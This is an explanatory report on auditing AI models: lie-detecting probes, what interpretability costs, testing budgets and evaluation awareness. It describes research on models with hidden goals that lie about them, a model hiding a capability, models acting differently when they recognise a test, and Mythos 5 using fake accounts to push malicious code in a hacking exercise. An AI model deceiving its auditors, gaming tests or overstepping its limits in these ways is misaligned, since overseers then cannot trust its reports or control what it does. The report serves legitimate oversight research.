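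Auditors may credit a model's internals with information they could have obtained by questioning the model well. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these two sources of information. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some were not trained to explain it, and some confidently described a different rule. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict the model's answers in 90 other cases.

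When the models' explanations were truthful, an auditor who read them predicted 81.8% of decisions correctly, compared with 79.4% for the best method that used the models' internals. When the explanations were false, an auditor who read them predicted 73.1% correctly, slightly worse than one who ignored them (75.0%). On the models with false explanations, the best internal method scored 78.7% by using gradients to estimate how much each fact affected the decision. Sparse autoencoders and other tools for reading activations added almost nothing, because they mostly reflected which facts were in the input, not which ones the model used.

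The gradient method's lead grew to about 10 percentage points when the auditor saw only three decisions. Access to a model's internals may therefore be most useful to an auditor who can query the model only a few times, provided the tool measures what the decision depends on.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much internals can improve the best possible predictions:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

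Here I is the information that the internal evidence adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already has from the transcript, the model's explanation and the new case. It is measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. If I is 0.005, the internal evidence can add at most 5 percentage points. If the auditor could already work out the decision from those sources, I is zero and the internal evidence adds nothing.

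### Trading access for data and computing

A regulator without access might make up for that with more queries or more compute. Goyal and colleagues tested this in three simulated audits. They varied the auditor's access, the number of queries or transcripts it had, and the size of the network it used to analyse them, and ran each combination 64 times.

They scored two of the audits by AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A lie detector gives each reply a score, and the auditor flags every reply above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest replies. The curve plots the share of lies caught against the share of honest replies flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest reply, counting ties as half:

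AUROC = P(score of a lie > score of an honest reply)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of the same width. With an AUROC of 0.98 and a threshold that flags 5% of honest replies, the detector catches about 90% of lies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it flags about 90 lies and 495 honest replies.

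The table summarises the three audits. In the fairness audit, Goyal and colleagues measured the average error of the auditor's estimate, so a larger reduction is better.

| Audit | Models | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger analysis network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness: how far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the network is large enough | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
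| Manipulation: did the developer report the model's response to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises AUROC from 0.50 by about 0.19 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps beyond the smallest networks |
| Lies: is a language model's reply a lie? | Four open-weight models | The first hidden layer adds 0.13 to AUROC; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with the most data |

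The fairness audit gained little from access because it only compares two averages of the model's outputs.

Access mattered most in the manipulation audit. The simulated developer substituted an input that reversed the model's prediction but still gave a plausible answer. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions scored 0.50, the same as guessing, no matter how many queries it made. The layers nearest the input carry traces of it that the prediction alone lacks. If the product is already on sale, a regulator might catch such substitutions more easily by sending the same questions from an undercover account and comparing the answers.

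In the lie audit of language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, a detector trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the models' hidden layers had an AUROC of 0.90. With access to the hidden layer nearest the output, it scored 0.92 when trained on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. Thirty times as much data could therefore make up for most of the missing access, but not all of it. The data isn't easy to collect, because someone has to establish whether the model lied in each transcript.

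The value of access also depended on the model. Detectors using only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. A rule that gives auditors enough access for one model might therefore give them too little for another.

With full access and the most data, the detectors' AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. If the scores again follow bell curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.67 that flags 5% of honest replies catches only about 15% of lies. In one new kind of lie, the model answers differently under pressure than in neutral conditions. Detectors for two of the models scored 0.49 and 0.47 on these lies, no better than guessing.

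More data made this problem slightly worse on average, and more access also made it worse for some lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the detectors partly learned to recognise when a model had been told to lie. A detector's score on its own test data is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect a lie that nobody asked the model to tell.

The study is better evidence about which resources matter than about how much of each an audit needs. The classifiers in the first two audits took only five inputs each, so they were far simpler than a frontier model. The language models in the third were much larger, but the lies came from a research dataset, not a real audit. Goyal and colleagues' charts also show the best of the 64 runs for each combination, which probably makes the detectors look somewhat better than is typical. Better methods, however, might achieve more with the same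 resources.

### The dispute over certifying a model from its internals

Some researchers doubt that interpretability can yet justify a firm claim that a model is safe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, say it is plausible that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many. But they think lie detectors are far from supporting claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence.

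The researchers tested two activation probes, a classifier that uses output probabilities, and an AI judge that reads the chain of thought. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing scores 0.5. When prompts told models to lie, the probes and the classifier had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85, and they tended to do better on more capable models. On models the researchers had trained to hide a belief, these three methods scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The AI judge scored 0.82, but partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought.

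Badly placed thresholds caused some of this drop. One probe's balanced accuracy on the trained liars was only 0.52, although its AUROC was 0.75. It still tended to score lies higher than honest replies, but the researchers had set its threshold using ordinary conversations, and that threshold didn't suit these models. An auditor would have the same difficulty with a new model, because they would have no known lies to use in correcting the threshold.

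Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in the code of an earlier probe study by Apollo Research. The study had reported catching at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies. Correcting the error lowered the share of lies caught to about 73%. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that earlier probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive.

A more basic problem is that researchers can test a lie detector only when they have another way to know that the model is lying. Their tests exclude lies they can't otherwise recognise, which may be the most dangerous.

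*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) gave a more optimistic answer. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, trained probes on about 163,000 varied transcripts, and some of the probes read several layers and many tokens at once. The researchers tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. Each model denied having a particular goal, which was a lie only if the model had that goal. The team removed the chain of thought, so an honest model and a lying one could give the same visible answer.

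The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. This is strong evidence that a model's internals can reveal some lies that no reader of the transcript could detect. The probes also did well on lies that nobody had planted for the experiment. When Chinese models made false statements about politically sensitive subjects, all the probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. That test was somewhat easier than real use, because the team left out answers that its AI judge rated neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive.

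An auditor might be able to detect lies from output probabilities alone, without access to activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the main probe. It may not be reliable for every kind of lie, since the classifier based on output probabilities in Cooney and colleagues' tests did no better than guessing on models trained to lie.

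Even the better probes could miss a goal that was active only for some users. One model steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials while flagging 2% of true denials. When the instructions described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role for free customers, might not "believe" it had the goal. An auditor who tested it only in that role would probably have found nothing, even with access to the model's internals. The team concludes that researchers need to understand such roles better before probes can support ambitious pre-release audits.

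Most of these experiments also use planted behaviours, which may be unusually easy to see from inside. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that arose without planting. For example, Google's Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma misread it only once in 30 attempts. They then asked an AI agent to predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

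Three tools that describe activations, including a sparse autoencoder, didn't improve the agent's predictions. Their output usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. One tool's output included that link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. In a model with a planted secret, the same kinds of tool can reveal a concept absent from the conversation, which gives the auditor a lead. Auditing games may therefore overstate how much these tools would reveal about faults that arise in ordinary training.

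This negative result is fairly credible, because several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which uses such tools itself. But it isn't evidence against steering, because the agent could read activations but not change them. An auditor who wants to know whether an edit matters can also make the edit and run the model again. The result is more worrying for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic's reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 used interpretability tools for such questions.

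Defenders of interpretability can reply that an unreliable tool is still useful if it suggests what to test next. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of a model's strange behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but auditors should ask a capable AI model for ideas before assuming they need access to the internals of the model they are auditing.

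### Which audit questions need internals

The value of internals depends on the question the auditor is asking.

| Audit question | Value of internals | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Unnecessary | More queries reduced the error more than access did |
| Does it have a fault that appears in ordinary replies? | Unnecessary | Using chat alone, the AuditBench agent found excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs |
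| Why did it give a particular answer? | Usually unnecessary if the auditor can edit the prompt and run it again | Three internal tools didn't improve predictions |
| Does it have a hidden behaviour that it won't admit? | Sometimes helpful | Internals helped with some AuditBench models, but better prompting helped more |
| Is it concealing a capability? | Helpful, especially fine-tuning | Fine-tuning exposed a sandbagging model that the British auditors had missed |
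| Did the developer pass off a response to another input as the real one? | Decisive if the auditor otherwise sees only bare predictions | Predictions alone gave an AUROC of 0.50, though only small classifiers were tested |
| Is a denial a lie when an honest model would use the same words? | Decisive, though output probabilities may be enough | FAR.AI's probes separated true denials from false ones on most of its models |
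| Is the model free of hidden aims? | Helpful but insufficient | Detectors often failed on new kinds of lie, and a goal may be active only for some users |

A regulator that has to negotiate for access may do best to seek something between an ordinary account and the full weights. Controlling the raw input, seeing output probabilities and fine-tuning the model each worked at least as well as reading activations in one of these experiments, and a developer can provide all three through an interface. If an auditor with deeper access reports finding no hidden aims, the regulator should ask which kinds the auditor looked for and how often its tools had detected known examples.

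## What an audit costs in computing and staff

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) argues that academic groups, AI safety institutes and journalists now run into limits on money before limits on technique. That is true of some kinds of testing, but an audit combines several kinds of work, and their computing costs can range from less than a dollar to millions.

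### How many tests a clean result needs

Developers charge for their models by the token. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*). GPT-6.2 Astra cost the same, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10 (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)).

The number of tests depends on how rare a fault the auditor wants to rule out. Suppose a model fails on a share p of tests, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

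(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can put an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. If the model failed more often than that, the auditor would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The table assumes that a chat test costs 5 cents (5,000 tokens at $10 per million) and that a long task for an AI agent costs $20.

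| Upper limit on the failure rate | Tests needed, with no failures | Cost as chat tests | Cost as agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $15 | $6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $150 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $1,500 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $15,000 | $6 million |

Fable 5.2 would cost $10 per million tokens if about 94% of them were input. If half were output, the 300,000 chat tests would cost $36,000, which almost any government could still afford.

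If the model fails a single test, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would need roughly 474,000 tests to support the same claim of 1 in 100,000. That rate still allows up to 100 failures in 10 million conversations, and the claim holds only if the tests resemble those conversations.

Staff can't realistically read 300,000 answers, so another AI model has to grade them. At Sol's input price, the grading would cost about $3,000. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, a person would need 25 hours to check those 300 answers at five minutes each. The auditor would also have to test the grader on known failures, because any failure it missed would count as a pass.

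### Long agent tasks

An agent works through a task in many steps and usually rereads its earlier work at each one, so it uses far more tokens than a chat. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ran Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting on tasks that included real coding jobs, scientific research in a terminal, office work and ordinary exam questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Each task took a weighted average of 44 minutes and cost $26.54, the highest cost of the 73 models in the comparison (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

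Twenty dollars is therefore a realistic price for a hard task on an expensive model. At 44 minutes each, 300,000 such tasks would take about 25 years if run one after another, or about nine days if run 1,000 at a time. To run that many at once, a regulator would need the developer to lift its usual limits on traffic.

Published evaluations are much cheaper because they are much smaller. Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents on shared tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the project's benchmarks at about $800. In *EarlyEval* (2026), running the most expensive of three models once through a set of software problems that include images cost more than $2,200. PaperBench, in which an agent must replicate 20 research papers,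 costs about $9,500 including grading.

A small regulator can afford any of these. But the leaderboard's runs were split among nine models, or about 2,400 runs each. Even if a model had behaved perfectly in every run, the auditor could conclude only that its failure rate was below about 1 in 800. Measuring what agents can do, as these benchmarks do, takes far fewer runs than ruling out something they rarely do.

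Measuring reliability also requires repeated runs. Hugging Face gives an example in which an agent scored 60% on single attempts but 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running every task on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000 for all nine models, or about $36,000 per model. A regulator doesn't need to test all nine.

Published costs are also a poor basis for a budget. Providers charge much less for input they have recently processed and stored in a cache. Fable 5.2 used 28.3 billion input tokens on Artificial Analysis' tasks, which would cost about $226,000 at the full price but less than $6,000 if they all came from the cache. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found a run of 50 coding tasks with a published cost of $489.29, 11.7 times the $41.76 that its token counts implied, because of how the leaderboard counted cached input. A regulator should pay for a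 small trial run before it commits to a large one.

Some researchers try to reduce the cost by testing less. Hugging Face reports that keeping only tasks of medium difficulty cuts the cost of agent tests by a factor of 2 to 3.5 without changing how the agents rank. *EarlyEval* describes a way to predict an agent's result partway through a task and stop early. Both methods suit a company choosing an agent, but an auditor looking for misconduct could miss it if it occurs in a skipped task or after the test stops.

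AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that too small a budget can also make a model look safer than it is. But spending more doesn't always help. In one web-browsing test described by Hugging Face, a $171 setup scored 42%, while a $1,577 setup with a different model scored 40%. An auditor therefore has to try several setups and budgets, and keep raising the budget until the score stops improving.

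*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year. It adds that any given ability soon becomes much cheaper. For example, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score about two months after Astra's release, at about 15% of the cost per task. A regulator can therefore save money by waiting to test an ability, but by then it is also cheaper for criminals to use.

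Specialists can replace some of the computing. Suppose they could design 3,000 tasks in which an agent was 100 times as likely to misbehave as in ordinary use. If the agent behaved well in all of them, the auditor could claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 in ordinary use, and the tests would cost $60,000 instead of $6 million. But it is hard to show that the factor is really 100. If it were only 5, the same result would support a limit of just 1 in 5,000.

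### Fine-tuning and probes

The computing needed for work on a model's internals depends on its active parameters, the weights it uses for each token, which in many large models are only some of the total. Running a model on one token, called a forward pass, takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, two for the forward pass and four to calculate how to change the activations and weights to reduce the error.

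Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on 2,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each takes 6 × 10^18 operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of the maximum speed of Nvidia's H100, would finish in about four hours. At the rental price Hugging Face assumes, $2.50 per H100-hour, this would cost about $10. In practice the model would need many chips to fit in memory, and they would not all be busy all the time. The auditor would also try different settings, but even 100 attempts would cost about $1,000 in computing.

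A probe is even cheaper. Recording the activations for 2,000 replies of 1,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes on the same chip and costs less than a dollar. Doing the same for FAR.AI's 163,000 transcripts would take about 23 hours and cost less than $60 if each were also 1,000 tokens long. Training the probe adds almost nothing. The main expense is paying the specialist who chooses the examples and checks the result.

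At these prices, the developer of a closed model can hardly refuse to do this computing because of the cost.

### Large interpretability tools

Sparse autoencoders are far more expensive because the auditor has to train a large second model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe how one works. It takes the list of activations x that a layer produces for one token, converts it into a much longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

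f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of adjustments, and x̂ is the rebuilt version. The function σ sets every feature below a threshold to zero, so only a few remain. Training reduces this total:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features that are not zero)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets its size.

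Each of the two tables has one weight for every pair of an activation and a feature. Here is what training would cost for a hypothetical frontier model whose layers produce 16,384 activations per token:

1. An autoencoder with a million features has 2 × 16,384 × 1,000,000 weights, or about 33 billion.
2. Training it on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 33 billion × 10 billion operations, or about 2 × 10^21.
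3. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, that is about 1,400 GPU-hours, or $3,500. (A GPU is the type of chip used here.)
4. For 100 layers, it is about 140,000 GPU-hours, or $350,000.

The model also has to process the 10 billion tokens to produce the activations. With 100 billion active parameters, this takes another 1,400 GPU-hours if the auditor records all layers at once. The recordings would fill about 33 petabytes at two bytes per number, so the auditor might prefer to regenerate them as needed. Software that skips the zeros could somewhat reduce the computing needed for training, while failed attempts and other versions would increase the total.

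Google's published projects suggest these estimates are reasonable. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), the company trained more than 400 autoencoders on two small models and parts of a larger one. It stored about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) of activations and used more than 20% as much computing as GPT-3's training. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so by the same rule 20% is about 6 × 10^22 operations. Under the illustration's assumptions, that would take about 44,000 GPU-hours and cost about $110,000. Google DeepMind (2024) put the same effort at about 15% of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the small models.

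Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of the newer Gemma 3 family, but the largest has only 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders of several sizes, with several penalties, at three places in every layer. They trained the million-feature version at only four layers of each model. A full set like the one in the illustration would therefore be ambitious even for Google. Google hasn't published the total cost of Gemma Scope 2.

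McDougall and colleagues call good sets of autoencoders expensive compared with probes and steering. They found that updated models cost less to cover, because an autoencoder trained on the original version needs only some further training to work on the version tuned for conversation. A regulator would save more by asking the developer for its existing autoencoders. Paying $350,000 for a new set would be hard to justify, because better prompting beat every internal tool in AuditBench.

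### If single neurons are readable

Some researchers now think auditors can do without the second model. They study neurons, the individual units inside the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. Many neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated ideas in the same ones. Researchers trained autoencoders to separate the ideas.

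In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were once the network's design was improved, with the same size and training data. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. He calls his essay a working hypothesis.

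Other work supports parts of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described with about as few neurons as autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, reports that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will activate.

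Anthropic tested whether individual neurons help with safety work. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated ideas at once. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, although some of this work compared each neuron with the same one in the original model, and an outsider may not have that model.

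Shone and Dunlap also studied models that researchers had trained to forget dangerous facts about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the facts rather than remove them. An auditor who relied on a low test score would have missed this.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the idea that large models are simple. Tigges and colleagues had kept only about 8% of the neurons in the relevant parts of one model and found that its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. The LessWrong post applies the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it needed for each token rose about twentyfold. An auditor might be able to read every neuron in a frontier model and still face far too many of them at once.

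If Cammarata is right, a regulator could skip the $350,000 of training and save even more on labels. Suppose an AI model reads 5,000 tokens of examples to label each feature, at Sol's input price of $2 per million tokens. Each label would cost 1 cent, so labeling the 100 million features in the illustration would cost $1 million. A model with 100 layers of 50,000 neurons would have 5 million neurons, and labeling their positive and negative activations separately would cost about $100,000. Auditors could reduce both costs by labeling only the features or neurons active in suspicious replies. They would still need access to the model's internals.

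### What people cost

Staff cost more than computing in most audits a small regulator could carry out. Technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn a salary of $1 million, which would pay for eight people at the top of the EU AI Office's advertised range, or for more than 60 rounds of 300,000 chat tests each.

Computing can cost more than staff when an investigation involves a lot of reading. METR used about $400,000 of free computing at OpenAI. Even at $1 million a year each, the three investigators' pay for their six days there would have been about $72,000, although writing the report took longer.

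### A year with ten people and $3 million

Suppose a regulator has ten staff, $3 million a year and ten new models to examine. The figures in this budget are invented, but the prices match those above.

| Item | Cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $1,500,000 | Five technical specialists, three investigators or lawyers, a language specialist and a director, at an average of $150,000 including taxes and pensions |
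| Office, secure systems, travel | $300,000 | Storage for confidential reports, visits to developers |
| Chat tests | $150,000 | 300,000 tests of each model |
| Agent tasks | $200,000 | 1,000 tasks for each model at $20 |
| Rented chips | $100,000 | 40,000 GPU-hours |
| AI grading and reading | $100,000 | Grading test answers, searching documents and logs |
| Outside specialists | $450,000 | 225 days at $2,000 a day |
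| Reserve for incidents | $200,000 | Extra tests or a short investigation |

Computing takes up $550,000, or about 18% of the budget, not counting the reserve. Staff take up half, but their whole payroll would cover only one or two people at the highest industry salaries. The regulator would probably have to recruit people who are early in their careers or who care more about the work than the pay, and expect to lose some of them.

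The regulator could, on its own, test ordinary products for common faults, attack their safeguards, and try the products in local languages. Its investigators could compare safety reports with the promises developers had made. It could also run an open-weight model with a trillion parameters on 16 rented GPUs for about 100 days, long enough to practise fine-tuning and train probes.

The regulator would have to buy or borrow expertise in subjects such as biology, which one permanent specialist couldn't cover. It could hire someone for a week to check a developer's probe, and rely on a larger institute for dangerous hacking tests. It could contribute to an investigation like METR's, but the computing alone would cost twice its reserve, so it would have to share the cost with other regulators or accept free use of the developer's models.

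A regulator with $3 million couldn't keep people permanently inside several companies, train autoencoders for each new model, or rule out rare misconduct by agents. If a model completed 1,000 tasks without a failure, the regulator could conclude only that its failure rate was below about 1 in 330. If the regulator dismissed all its staff and spent the whole $3 million on one model, it could run 150,000 tasks and, if none failed, lower that limit to 1 in 50,000.

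## Whether outside tests still work on models that recognise them

After a model completes 150,000 test tasks without a failure, an auditor can put an upper limit of 1 in 50,000 on its failure rate, but only if the model behaves in the tests as it would with real users. That assumption is getting harder to defend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

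### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to search the model's chain of thought for remarks that it suspects a test. Anyone who can see the chain of thought can do this, but the count depends on how the model tends to write. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, says that Mythos Preview made such remarks about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise more to extra refusals and new ways of phrasing them than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

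A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, and models can increasingly solve problems without written reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without showing its work, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

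Developers can look in a model's activations for signs that it recognised a test without writing so. Anthropic uses a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation into a description in words. An AI investigator uses this tool to examine a transcript, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts in Anthropic's automated audit scored at least 6 for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

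The 96% and the 43% come from different tests and count different things. AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic counted cases in which recognising the test seemed to affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic's figure calls for some caution, because Karvonen and colleagues found that tools similar to Anthropic's almost never captured the causal link between a prompt and a behaviour.

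cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether recognition made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the company's other results. Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed. The company's own *Risk Report* (2026) from August lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

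### How recognition weakens a clean result

The rule from the previous section can be extended to show how much is at stake. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate p when it doesn't recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share r of the tests, its chance of misbehaving in any one test is (1 − r) × p. After n clean tests, the upper limit on p becomes:

p ≈ 3 ÷ [n × (1 − r)]

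With 3,000 clean tests and no recognition, the limit is 1 in 1,000. The limit rises to 1 in 500 if the model recognises half the tests, and to 1 in 40 if it recognises 96%. At 96%, getting back to 1 in 1,000 would take 75,000 tests, which would cost $3,750 as chats or $1.5 million as agent tasks at the prices used earlier. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests is enough to reach that limit.

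This is the worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or behave the same either way, so an auditor can't simply use AISI's 96% as r. But the auditor usually doesn't know r, and the tests a model fails to recognise may be the mildest ones, because it is hard to make a realistic scenario in which a model could do something catastrophic.

### Recognising a test and behaving differently

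A model's ability to recognise tests matters to an auditor only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by Claude Sonnet 5's activations, but that evaluation awareness had so far affected the model's behaviour only modestly.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations, a gap in the direction that few people worried about. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other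 if it was incorrect. The gap between tests and real situations was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrong.

For these models, test scores made behaviour look worse than it was in real use. But a future model that correctly guesses what an auditor is looking for might do better in the test than in real use. An outsider can't measure the difference between test and real use without OpenAI's records of real use.

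Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, may already behave better when it knows about a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave it a task designed to tempt it into an improper shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence mentioning a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, so it justifies further study but doesn't establish how the model behaves in general.

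Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation at AISI and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

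Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nobody real was involved. This is good advice for a small regulator, because it means that a failure is still informative when the model recognises the test, and that recognition mostly makes passes less reliable.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 in this kind of situation because their training had improved or because they were aware of being evaluated (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). The transcripts would look equally clean under either explanation.

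### Who the model thinks is asking

A model can also respond to who the user appears to be. In August 2026, the non-profit lab Transluce published *user awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. These were 70 well-known AI figures, 70 invented people at the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. Claude saw each user's email address and a short note about their work. It then predicted its own behaviour in dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers and handled borderline requests.

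The average effects were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower out of 10. The effects were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, it treated such requests as suspicious 14 points more often.

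The researchers repeated two of the tasks on 24 models from six families. In 22 of them, stated confidence was lower when the user appeared to be Askell than when the user appeared to be an ordinary person, and the difference was significant in 16. The user's identity was mentioned in fewer than 3% of reasoning traces from the latest GPT and Claude models, compared with 64% from the older GLM-4.6. An auditor who reads only the reasoning would now miss most of this effect.

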